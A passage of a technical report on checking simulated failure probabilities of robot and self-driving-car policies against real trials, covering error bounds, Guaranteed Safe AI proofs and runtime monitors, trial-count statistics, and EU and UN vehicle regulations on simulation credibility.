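Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, whatever the current state. The state here includes a record of whether a failure has already happened. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, follow the overlap between the two distributions, meaning the probability that they have in common. They start with an overlap of 1, and each step preserves at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of it. After $H$ steps at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$ remains, so

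$$d\le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\le H\varepsilon$$

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, simply adds up the errors. Lobel and Parr point out that this can count more than 100% of the probability as wrong, while their version always stays below 100%.

| Largest error per step | After 100 steps | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 39% | 63% |
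| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.0000002 | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

For a 500-step task, keeping the total below 0.01% requires a per-step error of no more than one in five million.

Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches their limit, which proves that the limit can't be improved. The example has a good state and a bad one. In one version the system always stays in the good state, and in the other it has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to the bad one. Similarly, if a robot's simulated grip on a jar never slips but its real grip has a 0.0001 chance of slipping at each step, the robot drops no jars in simulation and 4.9% of them in reality after 500 steps. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this result that progress has to come from training simulators differently, not from better analysis of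 the same errors.

The example is a worst case, since every error pushes in the same direction and nothing corrects it. A policy that regularly receives new camera images can correct many small errors, and some errors make the simulated robot fail when the real one wouldn't. In practice the difference should often be much smaller than the limit, but a user who relies on the limit as evidence can't assume this.

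Ranking policies requires much less accuracy than estimating how often they fail, because a simulator can reverse the order of two policies only if the real gap between them is at most twice its error. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a paper on agents that do machine-learning work, applies this limit to the sum of the error that builds up over the steps and the error of whatever judges the outcome. With a perfect judge and an error of 0.0001 per step, the total over 500 steps is at most five percentage points, so the simulator can reliably pick a policy that is ten points better than its rivals. But it could also show no failures for a policy that really fails nearly 5% of the time.

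Errors at each step also add up in the limits on the ratio. Dupuis and colleagues show that their upper limit on the real failure probability rises to 100%, and so becomes useless, when the relative entropy (the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over real rollouts) exceeds $-\ln F_{\text{sim}}$. For a simulated failure probability of 0.01%, that threshold is 9.2. If each of 500 steps contributes 0.02, the total is 10, which is above the threshold. For normally distributed errors in movement, 0.02 corresponds to a shift of only a fifth of a standard deviation per step.

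### Guarantees proved inside a model

Mathematical proof might avoid some of these problems, because it can cover every rollout that a model allows instead of a sample. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes this approach for safety-critical AI systems such as self-driving cars and household robots. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

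Dalrymple and colleagues state plainly that such a guarantee is relative to the world model. If the verifier proves that the failure probability in the model is at most $p$, then in reality

$$F_{\text{real}}\le p+d$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance between the model and reality. A proof removes the random error that comes from testing a limited number of rollouts, and it can sometimes bring $p$ down to zero, but it leaves $d$ as it was. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple version of this themselves. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For an error of 0.0001 and 500 steps, that is 95.1%, so a flawless proof of safety is compatible with a real failure probability of 4.9%.

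Their main remedy is to build the uncertainty into the model, for example by giving friction a range of values instead of one. The verifier then has to prove the specification for every value in the range. If the real value is in the range, the proof also holds for the real robot, without adding $d$. The glass with the 6 cm base tips when the friction coefficient exceeds 3 cm divided by the height of the push. If the coefficient can be anything up to 0.5, the verifier can only prove the specification for pushes less than 6 cm above the table. This is more cautious than using a single estimate of 0.25, which would allow pushes up to 12 cm. If a sticky table raises the coefficient to 0.7, the glass can tip when the arm pushes it at 5 cm, and the proof no longer applies.

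This is better than simply trusting a simulator, but it leaves open whether the range includes everything that can happen. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says of the approach that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes a similar objection using the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the lander would land safely.

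*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original proposal, accepts that the guarantees concern a model and that no model is perfect. It argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be true even if nobody can predict the temperature itself. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They point out that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade after engineers had a better theory of structures. This is good evidence that models can help make failures rare, but engineers also had many years of real collapses to learn from, which developers of a new robot policy don't have.

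Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how they are made, from level 0 (no world model) to level 5 (the specification must hold in every possible world). A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect is at level 1. Most video simulators fit that description, so a proof about a policy inside one would carry little weight on this scale.

Both the original proposal and the reply also add a monitor that compares what the robot observes with what the model predicts, and hands control to a simpler backup controller if they disagree. In one such design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next two steps. Prediction errors build up far less over two steps than over 500. But the robot still takes 500 steps over the whole task, each with some chance of an event outside the model. The design reduces the real failure probability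 only if the backup can recover from those events. The backup may well correct an arm that gradually drifts off course, but it can't catch a jar that has already slipped out of the gripper.

The reply is also more cautious than the original proposal about where such guarantees will work. It recommends them for systems that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids, and describes them as less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do. A household robot working near someone's hands seems to fall into the harder category. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting the model include a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. For a robot near a hand, a set wide enough to be realistic may leave the robot able to do very little.

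According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the research programme that Dalrymple started at ARIA, a British government research agency, expanded from a narrow focus on controlling physical systems to include the verification of software and hardware. It did so mainly because AI was advancing faster than expected. The programme's May 2026 plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, still includes physical systems and seeks upper limits on the probability of harm. It calls for models that represent uncertainty both with and without known probabilities, and for checks during operation that observations fit the model.

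Another approach is to measure the gap between simulator and robot and include it in the proof. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) uses a simulator and this gap to calculate a lower limit on how well a real four-legged robot meets its specification. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) adds the measured gap to the simulator as uncertainty, then runs $N$ random rollouts and records the lowest safety score. With confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$, the chance that another rollout in the uncertain simulator scores lower is at most $\varepsilon$. The controllers that passed this test also succeeded in the paper's demonstrations on real hardware, including a four-legged robot.

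By that formula, showing with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 simulated rollouts, which is practical. The gap between simulation and reality is harder to establish. If the measured gap covers 99% of real rollouts, the other 1% could all be failures, which raises the guaranteed upper limit on the real robot's failure rate from 0.01% to 1.01%.

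## How to check a simulated failure probability against reality

Measuring the gap between simulator and robot requires real rollouts, so developers need to decide carefully which rollouts to run, what to settle beforehand and which numbers to report.

### Before the first trial

To test the arm that moves glass jars from a conveyor belt to a shelf, the tester first writes down the conditions of use: which jars, how many of them are wet, how fast the belt runs and how bright the warehouse is. The tester also writes down how often each condition occurs, because the failure probability depends on the mix. The starting conditions for the real trials are then drawn at random from that mix, because people who choose them by hand tend to pick scenes that are easy to set up.

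The failure needs an equally exact definition. "Drops a jar" could mean that the jar leaves the gripper before it reaches the shelf, falls more than two centimetres, or breaks, and these events can have very different probabilities.

The same definition of failure has to apply in simulation and on the robot. Nishizawa and colleagues had an operator judge real trials by a fixed written rubric. In simulation, they used a fixed rule about the objects' positions to represent the same end point. Both settings had the same time limit of one or three minutes, depending on the scene and task. An operator's judgments can still differ from a program's, as they may have in ManiGuard. Tracking the real objects and running the same program on both sets of positions would remove most of that difference.

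Next, the tester freezes the simulator, including the object models, friction values, controller settings and the method of judging outcomes. If the tester raises the friction after watching real jars stay in the gripper, they can no longer use those trials to measure the simulator's accuracy, because they chose the new value to fit them. Tuning on real trials is sensible, but the final check needs trials that weren't used for tuning.

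Evaluators should also decide in advance how many trials to run and what would justify discarding one. Otherwise, they may be tempted to stop after a lucky run of successes or dismiss a collision as a hardware fault.

### What to report

The tester pairs each real trial with a simulated one that starts from the same conditions. The report should give the two-by-two table of paired outcomes, both failure rates with intervals, the mean bias error and the ratio of the failure rates. For a single policy, the mean bias error is the simulated success rate minus the real one.

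The best policy in *SO-101 Bench* failed on 7 of 45 layouts in simulation and on 16 in reality. The simulated and real outcomes differed on 11 layouts.

| Quantity | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated failure rate | 16% | 8% to 29% |
| Real failure rate | 36% | 23% to 50% |
| Mean bias error (percentage points) | +20 | +7 to +33 |
| Real failure rate divided by simulated | 2.3 | 1.2 to 4.2 |

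The last interval comes from the logarithm of the ratio. With $x$ real failures, $y$ simulated failures and $k$ pairs that disagree, its standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{xy}}$$

Here that is 0.31, so the interval runs from the ratio divided by 1.85 to the ratio multiplied by 1.85. The formula is rough for small counts and does not work if either count is zero.

The ratio matters most for rare failures, because even a large relative error then gives a tiny bias.

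Pooling policies or conditions can hide the largest errors. Across all of ManiGuard's paired tests, real safety violations were 2.7 times as common as simulated ones. In the changed drawer scene, the ratio was 4.8 for π0.5 and 0.4 for GR00T N1.6. Multiplying every simulated rate by 2.7 would make the estimate for GR00T N1.6 in that scene worse, because it was already too high.

Reporting each condition separately requires many trials. With nine trials in one condition, three failures give an interval of 12% to 65% for the failure rate. The tester should decide in advance which few conditions matter most and give each of them enough trials.

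### Trying the cases that look safe

It is natural to spend scarce robot time on the cases that failed in simulation. Those trials are valuable for finding and fixing problems, but they can't establish a failure probability. Let $s$ be the share of rollouts that fail in simulation. Let $u$ be the real failure rate among those cases, and $v$ the real failure rate among the cases that succeed in simulation. Then

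$$F_{\text{real}}=s\,u+(1-s)\,v$$

Suppose the simulated arm drops a jar in 100 of 10,000 rollouts. The tester repeats those 100 cases on the real robot, which drops the jar in 60 of them, adding 0.6 percentage points to the real failure probability. If the real arm also drops the jar in 1% of the 9,900 cases that succeeded in simulation, those failures add another 0.99 points. The real failure probability is then about 1.6%, and more than 60% of the real failures come from cases that the tester never ran on the real robot.

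A tester who tried only the cases that look safe would learn $v$ but not how many of the predicted failures are false alarms.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of both kinds of case with a self-driving car. The car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Apollo, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated partway and walked on. The simulator reproduced GoMentum Station, a test site in California, in detail from laser scans and photographs. A program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A run was unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so an unsafe run was not always a collision.

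About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose seven to repeat on the track, where a pulley dragged a pedestrian dummy across the road. Two were unsafe in simulation. Three were marginal, meaning safe but with settings close to those of unsafe cases, and two were safe with only safe cases nearby.

| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
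|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

On the track, 5 of the 8 runs of cases predicted to be unsafe were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases predicted to be safe, 14 were safe. This is good evidence that simulation can find cases worth testing, since hardly any of the simulated cases were unsafe.

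It is much weaker evidence about missed failures. If the 15 runs were independent, one unsafe run would be compatible with a rate anywhere from 1% to 30%. Putting the measured rates into the formula gives

$$0.02\times\tfrac{5}{8}+0.98\times\tfrac{1}{15}\approx 1.3\%+6.5\%$$

so about five-sixths of the unsafe runs would come from cases that looked safe. This isn't a fair estimate, because Fremont and colleagues picked the cases by hand and ten of the 15 runs repeated marginal ones. But it shows how much a single surprise matters when nearly all cases look safe.

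In six of the seven cases, the average distance on the track was larger than the distance in simulation, so the simulator, if anything, underestimated the average distance. It missed the failure because the distance varied between runs. In the third marginal case, the car stayed well clear twice and came within 1.94 metres once. A single simulated run of each case can't show this variation, so a tester should repeat some cases both in simulation and on the track.

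Some of the variation arose because a person had to start the dummy when a timer ran out. To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues simulated several track runs again, five times each, using the actual timings from the track. They measured the worst deviation between two paths, counting a metre or a second as one unit. It was 5 to 11 between track and simulation, compared with 1 to 4 among the repeated simulations. They concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough for simulation alone to support guarantees about the real car.

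The recordings suggested different causes for the six unsafe runs. Before the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four other runs it kept switching between yielding and overtaking, and in the remaining one it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

None of these rates is the probability of failure in real use. The rate of five out of eight comes from two cases chosen because they looked dangerous. Even the 2% depends on the ranges the researchers gave the program, such as a delay of 7 to 15 seconds before the pedestrian sets off. If one right turn in 1,000 involved a pedestrian like this, and 2% of those turns were unsafe, the probability of this failure would be one in 50,000 right turns. Someone would have to measure how often right turns in real traffic involve such a pedestrian.

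To estimate a failure probability, the tester can choose cases at random within each group, testing a larger share of the predicted failures, and then weight the two groups' results by $s$ and $1-s$. Badithela and colleagues' SureSim uses randomly chosen paired trials to correct simulated averages, and it needed 20% to 25% fewer hardware trials in their experiments.

### The cost of checking directly

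Suppose a buyer wants evidence that an arm drops fewer than one jar in 1,000. If the true probability were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no drops in $n$ independent trials would be $0.999^n$. That falls to 5% when

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995$$

So about 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim at 95% confidence.

Estimating the probability takes more work than showing that it is below a limit. For the 95% interval to extend no more than half of $p$ on either side,

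$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\frac{p}{2}\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\approx\frac{15.4\,(1-p)}{p}$$

For one in 1,000, that is about 15,000 trials, in which the tester should expect about 15 failures.

| Failure probability | Failure-free trials needed to support a lower probability | Trials needed to estimate it to within half its value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
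| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |

At the manual pace that Sandhu and colleagues measured, 3,000 trials take about 200 hours of robot time and 120 hours of human work, which is a lot but feasible for a product. The 15,000 trials take about six weeks of running day and night at one station. Track tests are slower. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up the scenario, then another half day for around 25 runs. At that pace, 3,000 runs would take 60 full days, not counting the set-up.

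One failure raises the required number of trials from about 3,000 to 4,700, and two raise it to 6,300. The tester can't extend a failed test until it passes unless it was designed as a sequential test from the start.

A policy that meets the limit can also fail the test. If it drops one jar in 3,000 on average, a third of the limit, it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a drop. To have a 90% chance, it would need a failure probability of about one in 28,000.

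These numbers apply to one policy under one mix of conditions. Retraining the network produces a different policy, so strictly speaking the developer has to restart the count. The trials also have to be independent, so 3,000 rollouts in one afternoon's lighting provide less evidence than 3,000 spread over a season.

Running more simulated rollouts doesn't remove the need for real trials. To predict a real failure rate from a simulated one, a tester needs to know the ratio between them. Even with unlimited simulation, estimating that ratio to within a factor of two takes about eight real failures. For a failure that happens once in 1,000 rollouts, that means about 8,000 real trials. A tester could measure the ratio under harder conditions, where failures are common, but it may differ for rare failures.

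### What fewer trials can check

A trial without a failure still provides information if the tester records the safety margin, such as the gap between the arm and the glass.

Suppose 100 real trials give an average gap three standard deviations above zero. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the estimated chance of a collision is 0.135%, with a 95% interval of about 0.03% to 0.55%. A count of zero collisions in 100 trials would show only that the probability is below about 3%. The more precise estimate depends on the normal distribution being accurate for gaps smaller than any measured. The heavier-tailed distribution from the earlier comparison gives 0.69% for the same average and standard deviation, and 100 trials contain too few extreme values to tell the two distributions apart reliably.

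The second marginal case on the track shows how misleading this assumption can be. All five runs were safe, but fitting a normal curve to their distances gives a 6% chance of coming within 2.5 metres. Most of that 6% is due to one run in which the car stayed 14.38 metres away. If that distance had been 8.4 metres, like most of the others, the estimate would have been 1.4%. An unusually cautious run makes the car look more dangerous because it widens the fitted curve on both sides. With only five runs, either estimate would be very uncertain. Fitting only the smallest margins is a better method, but it requires enough trials to include a reasonable number of them, and it still assumes that the curve continues smoothly to zero.

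Near misses are another source of evidence. Suppose the simulated arm comes within a centimetre of the glass in 2% of rollouts, counting collisions, and the real arm does so in 6%. About 300 real trials are enough to show that the simulator underestimates how often the arm gets this close, but not how much it underestimates collisions. If the gap between arm and glass is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm in both cases, the real collision rate is 4.7 times the simulated one. Another distribution would give a different factor, and a sudden failure such as a frozen camera might cause collisions without any increase in near misses.

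A tester can check simulated contact forces without running the policy, by pushing a real glass at several heights with a force gauge, noting when it slides and when it tips, and repeating the pushes in simulation. Twenty pushes might have been enough to find out whether ManiGuard's simulated tableware was too hard to knock over. To estimate a failure probability from these pushes, the tester also has to assume that the real arm touches the glass as often, as hard and at the same heights as the simulated one.

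Testers can also measure the chance of contact and the chance of harm after contact separately. Suppose the arm touches a glass in one of every 50 rollouts and one touch in 20 knocks it over, so a glass is knocked over in one of every 1,000 rollouts. Estimating that rate to within half its value would take about 1,500 ordinary trials and 600 staged touches, compared with 15,000 trials for the direct method. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the staged touches resembling those in ordinary use. If a tester always nudges the glass gently and the policy sometimes swings the arm into it, the estimate will be too low.

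Staging also works for hazards that the simulator leaves out. A tester can freeze the camera 50 times and see what the arm does, then use the camera's logs to find how often images freeze. Staging covers only the faults that somebody thought of.

### What official rules require

Road vehicles are a useful comparison because regulators already accept simulation as part of the safety evidence for them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the EU's conditions for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. A separate part deals with whether a simulation is credible enough to use. It covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the system and its operating conditions.

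The manufacturer has to document all this in a "simulation handbook". Several requirements match the procedure for robots. The manufacturer must:

- store every version of the simulation whose results it uses for certification
- describe the scenarios and measurements used to compare simulation with reality
- find out which settings affect the results most
- calculate how uncertainty in the inputs, settings and modelling assumptions affects the results, and add safety margins accordingly

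The manufacturer should also try to separate uncertainty due to natural variation, such as differences between repeated runs, from uncertainty due to missing information, such as the true friction of a road.

The regulation requires the manufacturer to justify that the "tolerance for sim-real correlation" is acceptable for the purpose of the test. "Correlation" here does not mean a Pearson correlation across policies. The comparison can involve detection rates, positions and speeds over time, or the moment when the car starts to brake. Since accuracy means reproducing the measured data, the comparison is closer to checking absolute agreement than ranking. The regulation gives no number for the tolerance. The manufacturer sets the threshold during its own analysis and then has to show that the simulation meets it.

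This flexibility is reasonable, because a tolerance of 10 centimetres may be generous for parking and needlessly strict on a motorway. But a manufacturer can match positions and braking times within its tolerance and still have a poor estimate of how often rare collisions happen. The credibility rules do not explicitly require the manufacturer to compare simulated and real failure probabilities. The approval authority must assess the documents, but physical tests of the simulation tools are optional.

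The regulation supplements simulation with mandatory physical tests in a list of scenarios, including a pedestrian crossing the lane, and with reporting once the vehicles are in use. Manufacturers must report serious collisions without delay. In yearly reports, they must also show that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before the vehicles went on sale, counting events per hour of operation or kilometre driven. A large fleet can eventually provide enough real trials to measure the rarest failures, which no test track can do, but by then the public is exposed to the risk.

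*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. It added requirements for automated valet parking, as a step towards approving such vehicles in unlimited numbers, but did not change the part on the credibility of simulation.

The United Nations rules are newer. A UN forum on vehicle standards approved them in June 2026 as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two legal instruments is a draft UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, under which countries can recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027. It was still pending in late 2026.

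The other instrument is a global technical regulation, which countries may write into their own law (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must combine virtual, track and real-world testing in a documented safety case and keep monitoring the vehicles after deployment. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises an amendment proposed in June, which would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Neither summary gives a numerical tolerance or a required correlation.

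The draft UN Regulation also requires test evidence to provide "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", according to a clause quoted in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* by Foretellix, whose business is testing automated vehicles. This should discourage manufacturers from testing only the cases that failed in simulation. Coverage doesn't show the probability of failure, though, because a test can include every kind of junction without showing how often the car fails at any of them.

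UN working groups are discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unsettled questions.
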